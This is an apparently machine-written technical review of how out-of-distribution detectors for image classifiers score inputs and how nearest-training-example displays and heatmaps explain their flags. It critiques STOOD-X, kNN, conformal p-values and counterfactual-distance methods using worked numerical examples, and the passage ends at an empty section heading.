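# Explaining out-of-distribution decisions to users with nearest training examples and feature-importance maps

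## What does it mean to explain why an input was flagged as unfamiliar?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so it assigns one of them even to a picture of something outside the list, often with high confidence. An OOD detector is a second procedure that runs alongside the classifier and warns when this may be happening. The warning shows only that a score fell on one side of a threshold, and a person who has to act on it may want a reason. Researchers have mostly explained these warnings by showing the training examples that most resemble the input in the model's internal representation, or a map of the parts of the input that mattered to the decision.

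Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2025), in *STOOD-X METHODOLOGY*, give an example with all of these elements. They took a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and gave it a picture from NINCO, a set of images that show none of the ImageNet classes. The classifier labelled the picture "fox", but it shows a stone in the middle with more stones behind it. The detector gave the picture a score of 2% for membership of the training distribution, which marks it as very unfamiliar. They then displayed the picture next to the closest training images, with heatmaps for three patterns the network had detected. Two of the patterns, which they interpreted as a fox's face and a fox's back, appeared on the central stone. The third matched the stones in the background and also appeared in the neighbouring training images.

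### Detectors, scores and feature space

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines a detector by a scoring function S and a threshold λ. The detector flags an input x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise accepts it as in-distribution (ID). S(x) is the novelty score, which rises as an input looks less like the training data. Many papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means familiar. People choose the threshold, commonly so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out familiar inputs, which means that it flags one familiar input in twenty by design.

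S measures distance in many detectors, though not all. The first part of a classifier turns the image into a long vector of numbers, and the second part turns that vector into a class. The space of these vectors is called the feature space. Two inputs are close in it if their vectors are close, which is quite different from being similar pixel by pixel. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an input can differ only a little from the others in its pixels but a great deal in feature space.

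The word "feature" has two meanings here. An input feature is a part of the raw input, such as a pixel. An internal feature is one coordinate of the vector the network computes, often called a concept when it matches something people recognise, like a fox's face. "Feature importance" can refer to either. Sevillano and his co-authors use it for the share of influence each part of the image has on a decision, but they also rank internal features by importance and drop the lowest-ranked ones before measuring distances. Their fox display combines the two meanings, since each heatmap shows where in the image one internal feature was found.

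Researchers also disagree about which inputs are OOD. Zhang and colleagues call a distribution OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. By this definition, photographs of cars are OOD for an animal classifier. They are an example of semantic shift, where an input comes from a class the model never learned. The disagreement is about covariate shift, where a known class appears under changed conditions, such as blur, snow or a different scanner. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is one of the classifier's labels. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count corrupted ImageNet pictures as OOD and test whether their detector flags them.

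Researchers further divide OOD inputs into near (similar to the training data, hard to detect) and far (very different, easy to detect). For an ImageNet classifier, images from the NINCO dataset are near and handwritten digits are far. The distinction is loose. When there are few classes, Zhang and colleagues base it on image content, but ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they sort the OOD test sets for ImageNet by how poorly existing detectors perform on them.

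### How good is a detector? AUROC and FPR95

Nearly every paper on detectors reports AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ID input, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

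Suppose twenty familiar images have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD images score 12.5, 16.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The OOD image at 12.5 scores higher than 12 of the familiar images, the next two score higher than 16 and 18, and the last two score higher than all 20. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 86 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 86%. To accept 95% of the familiar images, the threshold has to be between 19 and 20. Three of the five OOD images fall below it, so FPR95 is 60%. A detector can rank inputs quite well and still accept most OOD inputs at the threshold in use.

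Karmacharya and colleagues built a detector that beat seven established ones on average when attached to a vision transformer, a common type of image network. On two near-OOD sets, it reached an AUROC of 87.3% and an FPR95 of 47.8% (NINCO), and 72.6% and 83.8% (SSB-Hard). On handwritten digits, it reached 98.6% and 3.5%. A missing flag is therefore least informative in the near cases, where a person would most need help.

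The meaning of FPR95 in these tables depends on which inputs a paper treats as the positive class. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the original benchmark paper, treats familiar inputs as positive, which gives the FPR95 described here. Its successor treats OOD inputs as positive, so FPR95 becomes the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the toy example, that would be 40% instead of 60% for the same detector and images.

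### Two families of explanation

Explanation by example shows the user other cases to compare with the input. For a distance-based detector, the natural choice is the nearest neighbours, the training examples closest to the input in feature space, because the score depends on their distance from the input. A variant shows prototypes, which are typical examples of a class. Counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the decision to change, are also explanations by example. The user judges whether the input and the examples have anything relevant in common, but the display doesn't show which similarities the network detected.

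A feature-importance explanation assigns each part of the input a share of some model output, usually shown as a heatmap over the image. Some methods rerun the model many times on altered inputs without using its internal structure. Others do use that structure. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for instance, passes the output backwards through the layers and divides it up at each one. Most heatmap methods were built to explain the classifier's label, which is a different output from the novelty score.

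### Four things a user might conclude

Someone who looks at the fox display could come away believing any of these:

1. The detector computed its score this way (the faithfulness claim).
2. The input really is unlike the training data (the novelty claim).
3. The classifier's answer is probably wrong (the error claim).
4. The classifier has learned a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it (the spurious-feature claim).

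They can come apart, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Faithfulness concerns only how the system works, so an explanation can be faithful to a detector that is mistaken. An explanation can also accurately describe the classifier when the user needs to understand the detector. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with four images that a classifier labelled "dolphin". Two were familiar and two were OOD, and the detector got one of each pair right. A heatmap of the evidence for "dolphin" might explain the label on each image, but since all four labels are the same, it cannot by itself explain why the detector flagged some images and not others. Choi and colleagues also found that concepts learned to explain a classifier could not simply be reused to explain its detector.

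A claim that an input is novel is about where the input came from, and distance in feature space is only a proxy for that. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily, and a standard distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, used a skin-lesion classifier that had seen no images with ink marks on the skin, so red ink and black ink were equally new to it. Yet the AUROC of one common detector was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions the classifier had learned to recognize. The score partly reflects what the classifier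 is sensitive to, and it may barely change in response to novelty elsewhere in the image.

When novel inputs are rare, most flags can also be false alarms. If the toy detector above, with its FPR95 of 60%, is run on 1,000 images of which 20 are OOD, it flags 8 of those 20 and about 49 of the 980 familiar ones. Roughly one flag in seven is then correct, and the other six are false alarms even if their explanations are perfectly faithful.

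When an input is flagged as unfamiliar, the classifier's label must be wrong if the class is new, but may well be right if only the conditions have changed. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. A detector that flagged everything at the first step would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. Classifiers also make errors on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated an ideal detector that never confuses in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and in most of their new-class tests it still missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes. They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*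 (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection for landing aircraft, treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and catching errors as separate, complementary kinds of monitoring.

Unlike the others, the spurious-feature claim is about the model's behaviour across many inputs, and it can apply even when an input is not flagged. Sevillano and his co-authors also show a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, which their detector accepted with a score of 52%. One of its three most prominent internal features responded to the head of the man holding the fish. They interpret the stony background in the fox picture as a similar learned bias. This is reasonable, but one picture and a few neighbours cannot show how much the label "fox" depends on stones, or how often foxes and stones appear together in the training set.

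### Who is asking

In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on retinal scans from two categories, normal eyes and eyes with abnormal blood-vessel growth. They then tested it on two other conditions, swelling caused by diabetes and drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The classifier still gave each of these scans one of its two labels, so some diseased eyes could be labelled "normal". With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar scans, about a quarter of the scans with an unseen condition were not flagged.

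When a flag appears, the clinician needs to know whether to disregard the label for this patient, which is the error claim. The novelty claim helps if it comes with some idea of what is new, since an unknown disease and a new scanner call for different responses. Similarly, a factory inspector looking at a metal nut with an ink mark on it must decide whether to keep the part or pull it off the line. Neither of them can retrain the model, and learning about its general behavior is of limited use for these immediate decisions.

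A developer who audits the model, by contrast, treats single cases as samples of how the system behaves. The developer wants to know whether the explanation accurately reflects the model's computation and whether it points to a spurious feature that more data or retraining could remove. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) traces this division to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, when developers wanted to verify how a system worked and users wanted assurance that they could trust its outputs.

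The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that engineers and data scientists were by far the main users of explanations of single predictions, which they used to check models before release. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) adds that researchers often designed the algorithms with such people in mind, so the algorithms' value to end users is unclear. Sevillano and his co-authors expect one "final user" to do both the user's job of deciding whether the fox picture should be processed and the developer's job of noticing and reporting that the model relies on background stones. A clinician could perhaps make the first decision using the display, but is unlikely to know the training data well enough to do the second job.

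## How do distances to training examples become a novelty score?

A distance-based detector has to turn the distances between an input and many training examples into a single number. It usually uses the distance to the k-th nearest example, for some fixed k. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, were the first to show that this works well for deep image classifiers, and it is still a standard baseline. *MOOD* (2026), for example, compares 17 detection methods on models that predict the properties of materials, and one of them averages the distances to the 20 or 50 nearest examples. STOOD-X, the detector that gave the picture of stones a score of 2%, compares the same kind of distances with those among the training examples and reports the result as a p-value.

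### The k-nearest-neighbour detector

The detector needs a trained classifier and its training images, but no examples of OOD inputs. It works as follows:

1. Run each training image through the network and store the vector from the penultimate layer, the last one before the network computes its class scores.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1 and only its direction matters.
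3. Extract and normalise the new input's vector in the same way, and measure its distance to every stored vector.
4. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest, r_k, as the novelty score.
5. Flag the input if r_k is above a threshold, usually one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

Suppose k = 3 and the three closest training images are at distances of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The novelty score is the distance to the third closest, 0.50. Averaging the three distances would give 0.45, and Sun and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

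The method depends on normalising the feature vectors, which means scaling each one to length 1. Two images can contain the same mix of internal features at different strengths, with vectors such as (3, 4) and (6, 8). These vectors point in the same direction but are 5 units apart, and normalising reduces that distance to zero. Familiar images tend to have longer vectors than OOD images, so without normalisation the distances between familiar images can be large. On ImageNet, normalising lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

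The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour works as a novelty score because it roughly measures density. If that distance is r_k, a ball of radius r_k around the input contains k of the n training vectors. The density there is about k/n divided by the ball's volume, which grows steeply with r_k, so a large r_k means that training examples are sparse. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier that uses this density estimate, provided that OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions. OOD inputs that resemble the training data often violate this condition. For instance, a network trained on cats placed dogs among the cats, in a dense region.

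A very small k makes the score depend on one or two training images, which may be unusual. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best k depends on the size of the training set. When they kept only a random 1% of the ImageNet images, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10, and FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

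Sun and colleagues compared their nearest-neighbour detector with one based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the centre of each class and assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. With ordinarily trained networks, the nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR95 of 29.2% on CIFAR-10 and 54.7% on ImageNet, while the Mahalanobis detector had 37.9% and 87.4%. The nearest-neighbour detector's ImageNet results ranged from 10.9% on pictures of textures to 78.2% on photographs of places. Its averages fell to 11.1% on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on ImageNet when the networks were trained with a method that pulls images of the same class together in feature space. A picture's distance from its neighbours can therefore depend on how the network was trained.

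### Comparing the input with its neighbours' neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour detector applies one threshold everywhere, but feature space is not equally crowded everywhere. The training images of one class may lie close together while those of a more varied class are spread out, so a distance of 0.50 could be remarkable in the first class and ordinary in the second. Sevillano and colleagues deal with this by judging the input's distances against those of its neighbours:

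1. The classifier predicts a class, and the detector looks for neighbours only among training images of that class.
2. It finds the K nearest ones by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths.
3. For each neighbour, it finds that neighbour's own K nearest neighbours and records the distances.
4. A one-sided Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test then checks whether the input's distances tend to be larger than the neighbours' distances. The p-value is the detector's score, and a low one means that the input is unfamiliar, so this is an ID score.

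The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the distances, so it needs no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Its statistic, U, is calculated by pairing every distance in the first group with every distance in the second and counting the pairs in which the first is larger.

With K = 3, the input has three distances, again 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. Each of its three neighbours also has three distances, so the pool contains nine: 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.42. The input's 0.40 is larger than eight of them, and its 0.45 and 0.50 are larger than all nine, so U is 8 + 9 + 9 = 26 out of a possible 27. There are 220 ways to choose which three of the twelve ranks belong to the input, and only two of them give a U of 26 or more. If all 220 were equally likely, the p-value would be 2/220, or about 0.009. At a significance level of 5%, the detector flags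 the input.

If the same input were in a sparser region, where the pooled distances are 0.30, 0.35, 0.38, 0.42, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60, U would fall to 14 and the p-value would rise to 0.5, so the detector would accept the input. The k-nearest-neighbour score is 0.50 in both cases.

Because the score is based on ranks, it stops changing once an input is far enough from the group. In the first example, the p-value would be 1/220 whenever all three of the input's distances were above 0.42, so an input just outside the group would get the same score as one in a remote part of feature space.

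The local outlier factor, introduced in 2000, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Sun and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and got an FPR95 of 40.1%, against 11.1% for the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour on the same vectors. Local comparison therefore does not by itself improve detection, so evidence for STOOD-X's advantage has to come from its own tests.

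STOOD-X compares an image only with training examples of the predicted class, so it may flag a familiar image that the classifier has mislabelled. For example, a low score for an image labelled "fox" means that the image is unusual for a fox, but it may still be quite similar to training images of wolves. A search over all classes would accept the image if its distance from the wolf images were normal. Sevillano and colleagues consider it an advantage that the detector can also pick out familiar images near the boundary between two classes, where the classifier is unsure. This should help to catch errors, but it makes a flag weaker evidence of novelty.

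### Is the p-value the probability that the input is familiar?

The score used by Sevillano and colleagues is a p-value, the probability of getting a U at least this large *if* the input's distances and the neighbours' distances come from the same distribution. They describe it as a percentage that indicates how likely the input is to belong to the training distribution, and a user who sees "2%" will probably read it the same way. But that likelihood also depends on how common OOD inputs are and how they usually score.

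In the earlier mix of 20 OOD images among 1,000, an exact p-value would be 1% or less for about 10 of the 980 familiar images. If 6 of the 20 OOD images also score this low, 10 of the 16 low-scoring images are familiar, or about 62%. If 500 of the 1,000 images were OOD and the same share of them scored this low, only about 3% of the low-scoring images would be familiar, even though the p-value is the same. Scores in the middle of the range are also easy to misread. An exact p-value would spread familiar images evenly between 0% and 100%, so a familiar image would be as likely to score between 0% and 10% as between 90% and 100%.

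The STOOD-X score is also probably not an exact p-value. The calculation of 2/220 assumes that each of the twelve distances was equally likely to have any rank. But the input's three distances are all measured from the input, so if it lies slightly to one side of its class, all three grow together, and they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The neighbours' distances have the same problem, and if two neighbours are close to each other, the distance between them can enter the pool twice. The comparison may also be biased against new images, because the neighbours are training images, and networks often place training images closer to one another than to new images of the same class.

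These problems get worse as K grows. With K = 500, the test compares 500 distances with 250,000 and treats them as independent, so a very small difference becomes significant. If the input's distance is larger in 55% of the pairs instead of 50%, the standard formula gives a p-value of about 0.00005. By the same formula, a score of 52% means the input's distance is larger in 50% of the pairs, and a score of 2% means it is larger in 53%. If Sevillano and colleagues used this K for their two examples, the distances for the fish they accepted and the stones they flagged differed much less than the scores suggest.

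The score can still rank inputs well. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring or halving every p-value would leave it unchanged. A good AUROC therefore doesn't show that about 2% of in-distribution images get a p-value of 2% or less. Checking that requires running the detector on many new in-distribution images and counting how many do.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values build this check into the calculation. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set aside some familiar examples that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and compute the novelty score of each. For a new input, the p-value is

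p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the input's) / (1 + size of the calibration set).

Suppose the calibration set is the twenty familiar images from the earlier AUROC example, which scored 1 to 20. An input with a score of 18.5 has two calibration scores above it, so its p-value is 3/21, or 0.14. An input with a score of 25 has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, which is the lowest possible with twenty images. With 1,000 images, the lowest would be about 0.001.

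A familiar input is guaranteed to get a p-value of t or less with a probability of at most t. If a user flags everything at 0.05 or below, familiar inputs will cause false alarms at most 5% of the time. This holds because a familiar input is another draw of the same kind as the calibration examples, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that a weak detector still has valid p-values, but that they may be uninformative and reveal few real anomalies.

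The method works with any fixed score, including r_k. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) apply it to a range of OOD scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. One could also apply it to STOOD-X by computing the STOOD-X score for a few thousand held-out images and reporting how many score as low as the new input. The dependence between distances would then not matter, because the method compares whole images with each other.

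The guarantee requires two conditions. First, the scoring rule must stay fixed after training and not adapt to the calibration set or to new inputs. Second, a familiar new input must be interchangeable with the calibration examples, a condition called exchangeability, which holds when all of them are independent draws from one distribution. Successive video frames violate exchangeability, and so do hospital scans if the calibration set comes from an old scanner and the new scans from another. A weighted version of the method gives more influence to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that it cannot correct for inputs outside the range of the calibration data.

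Conditions often change in use, which can break the exchangeability that the 5% limit on false flags depends on. If blurred dogs start to arrive, researchers who count them as familiar can no longer rely on the limit, while for those who count them as OOD, the extra flags are correct. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses conformal scores to decide what is OOD but does not claim the guarantee, because exchangeability may not hold at that stage.

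Even when both conditions hold, the limit applies only to the average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate with a user's single set can exceed it. Novello and colleagues measured this effect with 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each. With the p-value threshold at 0.1, the actual false-alarm rate varied around 10%, as expected from theory. In theory, nearly all the rates should fall between 9.4% and 10.6% for calibration sets of this size, and between roughly 4% and 16% for sets of only 100 images. With a stricter p-value proposed by Bates and colleagues, the limit holds for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but more outliers go undetected.

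Even with the 5% limit, most flags can be false alarms when novel inputs are rare. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure adjusts the cut-off for a whole batch of p-values so that the expected share of false alarms among the flags stays below a chosen level. This requires much smaller p-values. For example, flagging 20 out of 1,000 images with an expected false-alarm share of at most 10% requires p-values of 0.002 or less for all 20, and so a calibration set of at least 499 images. None of these methods gives the probability that a particular input is familiar, or limits how many OOD inputs the detector misses.

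### How well does STOOD-X detect OOD inputs?

In their April 2025 preprint, Sevillano and colleagues compared STOOD-X with eleven other detectors on the OpenOOD benchmarks. A journal version by Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera (2026), *STOOD-X*, followed in *Pattern Recognition*. The preprint gives these AUROC figures for STOOD-X and the k-nearest-neighbour detector (KNN):

| Training data and network | KNN, near-OOD | STOOD-X, near-OOD | KNN, far-OOD | STOOD-X, far-OOD |
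|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 90.7% | 89.5% | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 80.2% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 81.2% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet18 | 81.8% | 82.2% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.1% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 74.1% | 81.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% |

On CIFAR-10's small images, the simpler detector is slightly better. On the full ImageNet, STOOD-X is nearly 8 points better with both networks on near-OOD inputs, where a gain is most useful. On far-OOD inputs, it is 1.4 points better with the vision transformer and 3.3 points worse with ResNet50.

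The comparison with other detectors is harder to interpret. STOOD-X has the best near-OOD result of all twelve with the vision transformer. But with ResNet50, the preprint reports AUROCs of 36.3% on near-OOD inputs and 30.5% on far ones for ASH, a method that simplifies the network's internal features before scoring. Both are worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues measured 78.2% and 95.7% for ASH with the same training data and type of network. The two teams apparently used differently trained copies of ResNet50, since one classified 80.4% of ImageNet images correctly and the other 76.2%, and some detectors may be very sensitive to this. The nearest-neighbour results agree much better (71.1% and 90.2% in the earlier benchmark), so the comparison in the table is more reliable.

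STOOD-X needs many neighbours to do well. With the vision transformer, near-OOD AUROC rises from 72.3% at K = 9 to 80.2% at K = 144 and 81.7% at K = 500. Far-OOD AUROC rises from 74.8% to 88.4% and then 91.2%. At K = 9, the detector is worse than KNN on both, and its FPR95 is 100%, the worst possible value. This is likely because a rank test on few distances gives many inputs the same extreme score, so no threshold can separate them. Going from 500 to 5,000 neighbours adds only 0.2 points on near-OOD inputs and 1.0 on far-OOD inputs, while computing time grows from 30 to 269 seconds. Sevillano and colleagues therefore chose 500. An ImageNet class has only about 1,200 training images, so the 5,000 neighbours cannot all have come from the predicted class, although the method prescribes this.

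They also tried dropping the less important internal features before measuring distances. On CIFAR-10, keeping only an eighth of them reduced near-OOD AUROC from 89.5% to 87.9%. On ImageNet, the same reduction barely changed AUROC, which went from 77.7% to 77.5% with ResNet50 and from 81.5% to 81.6% with the vision transformer. They suggest that many features in these networks are redundant or only add noise, and that a detector with fewer features is easier to explain. Using fewer features does help with explanation, but an eighth of ResNet50's 2,048 features is still 256, far more than anyone will look at.

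For each network, Sevillano and colleagues kept the share of features that gave the highest near-OOD AUROC and reported results on the same benchmarks. This favours the new method, because the highest score may be partly due to luck. Zhang and colleagues had added separate validation images to OpenOOD so that researchers would not tune detectors on the test data. The choice of features cannot have mattered much, since the options differ by at most 0.2 points on ImageNet near-OOD inputs and the lead over KNN is almost 8. The choice of K matters far more, but the results improve so steadily up to 500 that tuning on separate validation images would probably have led to a similar value.

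The reported figures for the vision transformer, 81.9% and 92.2%, are also higher than any result the preprint lists for K = 500, where the best are 81.7% and 91.2%. They are closer to the results for K = 5,000. With the best K = 500 results, STOOD-X would still be ahead of KNN, by 7.6 points on near-OOD inputs but only 0.4 on far-OOD ones. STOOD-X differs from KNN in two ways: it searches only the predicted class, and it compares the input with its neighbours' neighbours. The preprint does not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which one produces the gain.

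## What do the nearest training examples tell a user?

A row of nearest neighbours shows the user part of the calculation behind a distance-based score, but many detectors don't use distances. A common baseline flags an input if the classifier's highest class probability is low. One can still find the training images nearest to that input, but they weren't used to compute the score. For example, suppose the five stored images nearest to an input are at distances of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55. With k = 3, the k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the third nearest image, 0.50. Deleting the two nearest images from the stored set raises this score to 0.55, but it doesn't change the highest class probability unless someone also retrains the network.

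Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, raise a similar objection to explaining a classifier's label with neighbours. The search runs after the classification and finds images that played no part in it, so it is unclear how far the network used the same reasoning for them. They instead trained a network that computes its class scores from each input's similarity to a fixed set of prototypes, which are real training images. Its outlier score is 1 minus the average of the highest similarities, so similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of 0.2. The images shown to the user then contribute to both the label and the outlier warning, but the developer has to train a new network, while a neighbour search works with an existing one.

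*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for text, where retrieval finds training texts that the model represents similarly but that did not necessarily cause its output. Whatever the detector, a person still has some reason to believe that an input is new if even the closest training images show something else. But unless the detector's score depends on distances, the neighbours are not evidence of how it was computed.

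### What a row of neighbours leaves out

A nearest-neighbour search always returns something. STOOD-X searches only the predicted class, so it would return foxes for any picture that the classifier labels "fox", however far they are from that picture. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) compares two rules for when an example applies to an input. One requires the example to be the nearest in the set, and the other requires it to lie within a fixed distance of the input. Under the "nearest" rule, every input gets an explanation, but a person can hardly check it without access to the whole set. Under the fixed-distance rule, an unfamiliar input may get no example, which would itself be informative.

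The user therefore needs to see the distances, along with a normal distance for comparison. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a degree of similarity is hard to interpret, and few people would know what a distance of 0.50 means. A caption could add that the third-nearest neighbour is within 0.30 for 95% of held-out fox pictures.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built a comparison of this kind into a classifier. The classifier finds the input's neighbours at every layer of the network, counts how many have a label other than the predicted one, and compares the count with those for held-out familiar examples. This gives a "credibility" score, which is low when the training data give the prediction little support. On images that were geometrically transformed or came from unknown classes, credibility was below 10%, while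 an ordinary network's confidence was between 20% and 50%. But since the method counts labels, an input far from all the training data could still get a high score if its neighbours all had the predicted label.

The displayed images may also be a small part of what the score depends on. Sevillano and colleagues compute the score from 500 neighbours but show the user only two. The 500 make up roughly 40% of an ImageNet class, and the two nearest are not typical of the rest. If the training set contained two foxes on stony ground, they might appear beside the picture of stones while the other 498 neighbours showed foxes in grass. Showing the 1st, 100th, 250th and 500th neighbours would be more representative. The display also omits the other half of the test, the distances between the neighbours and *their* neighbours.

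Examples that are close in feature space may not look alike. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) warns that similar examples can confuse or mislead people when the distance measure does not match human intuition. The nearest example also depends on which layer's features the search uses. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) checked how often the training image nearest to each of 1,000 test images had the label the network predicted. On CIFAR-10, this happened for 33% of test images when they searched the first layer and 88% when they searched the last. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figures were 96% and 99.8%.

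### Like and unlike neighbours

Because STOOD-X shows neighbours only from the predicted class, the user cannot see whether another class is closer. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, show neighbours from the other classes too. Their detector uses counterfactuals, which are small changes to an input that make the classifier choose a different class. It relies on earlier findings that OOD inputs tend to lie closer than familiar ones to the boundaries between classes. It works as follows:

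1. Extract the input's vector z from the penultimate layer.
2. For every class y except the predicted one, find a counterfactual CF(z, y), a vector near z that the classifier would assign to class y.
3. Measure the distance from z to each counterfactual, and divide it by the distance from z to μ, the mean of all the training vectors.
4. Average the results over the C − 1 other classes:

score = 1/(C − 1) × Σ ‖CF(z, y) − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

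This is an ID score, so a low value means the input is unfamiliar. Suppose there are three classes and the input is 10 units from the training mean. If the counterfactuals for the other two classes are 2 and 4 units from the input, the score is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. If they are 1 and 2 units from the input, the score is 0.15, and the detector is more likely to flag the input.

Stoica and colleagues tried two ways to find the counterfactuals. NNCE takes the nearest training vector that the classifier assigns to the other class. NICE copies some of that vector's values into the input's vector to find a mixture that changes the class but stays closer to the input. On CIFAR-10, NNCE scores averaged 0.32 for familiar images and 0.19 for pictures of house numbers. NICE scores averaged 0.14 and 0.07.

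With NICE, the new detector had an FPR95 of 25.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 24.1% for the k-nearest-neighbour detector. With NNCE, it had 13.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 53.3%, and 33.6% on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, compared with 39.0%. The new detector's results also varied widely between test sets. On ImageNet-200, it wrongly accepted 1.6% of the images in one OOD set and 73.6% in another.

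Stoica and colleagues explain a decision by retrieving two kinds of training images. The *nearest like neighbours* are the closest images from the predicted class. The *nearest unlike neighbours* are the closest images from each of the other classes, sorted by distance.

Stoica and colleagues demonstrate the use of nearest training examples with a small network trained on the MNIST digits 0 to 5, treating 6 to 9 as OOD. The detector reached an AUROC of 89.20% and an FPR95 of 44.26%, so it accepted almost half of the unseen digits at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. The network labelled one "8" as a "3". The closest 3s looked quite different from it, and the nearest examples from other classes showed that it was closer to the 2s. Stoica and colleagues argue that a user can see the input is something new because it matches none of the retrieved images well. In their other example,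 the network labelled an oddly written "5" as a "0", but the closest class was 5, so the user can recognise a known digit and correct the label.

In both cases, the input is closer to another class than to the predicted one. Users can tell the cases apart only because they can see that an 8 is not a 2 and that a 5 is a 5. Someone who had never seen drusen might not be able to do this with retinal scans. The display may therefore help most when users could have identified the input without it.

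When the nearest training example has a different label from the model's prediction, how much that should worry the user also depends on the data. In Yadav and Chaudhuri's networks, this happened for 0.2% of MNIST images but 12% of CIFAR-10 images. Such a mismatch is therefore a strong warning sign on MNIST but a weak one on CIFAR-10.

The display only partly reflects how the detector works. The score uses only the counterfactuals and the training mean, so the like neighbours play no part in it as neighbours. With NICE, the counterfactuals are constructed vectors, so the unlike neighbours on display aren't exactly what the detector measured. Stoica and colleagues write that the detector flagged the "5" because it lies in a sparse region, but the score does not measure sparsity. An input extremely far from all the training images would be about as far from the other classes as from the training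 mean, so its NNCE score would be close to 1, well above the CIFAR-10 average of 0.32 for familiar images. By the formula, the detector would accept it. A user would therefore be wrong to conclude that the detector flags inputs because nothing in the training data is close to them.

Stoica and colleagues say the display reduces overreliance on the model, but they did not test this with users and leave such studies to future work. They acknowledge that the display's practical usefulness is hard to assess from qualitative case studies.

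### Similar examples and influential examples

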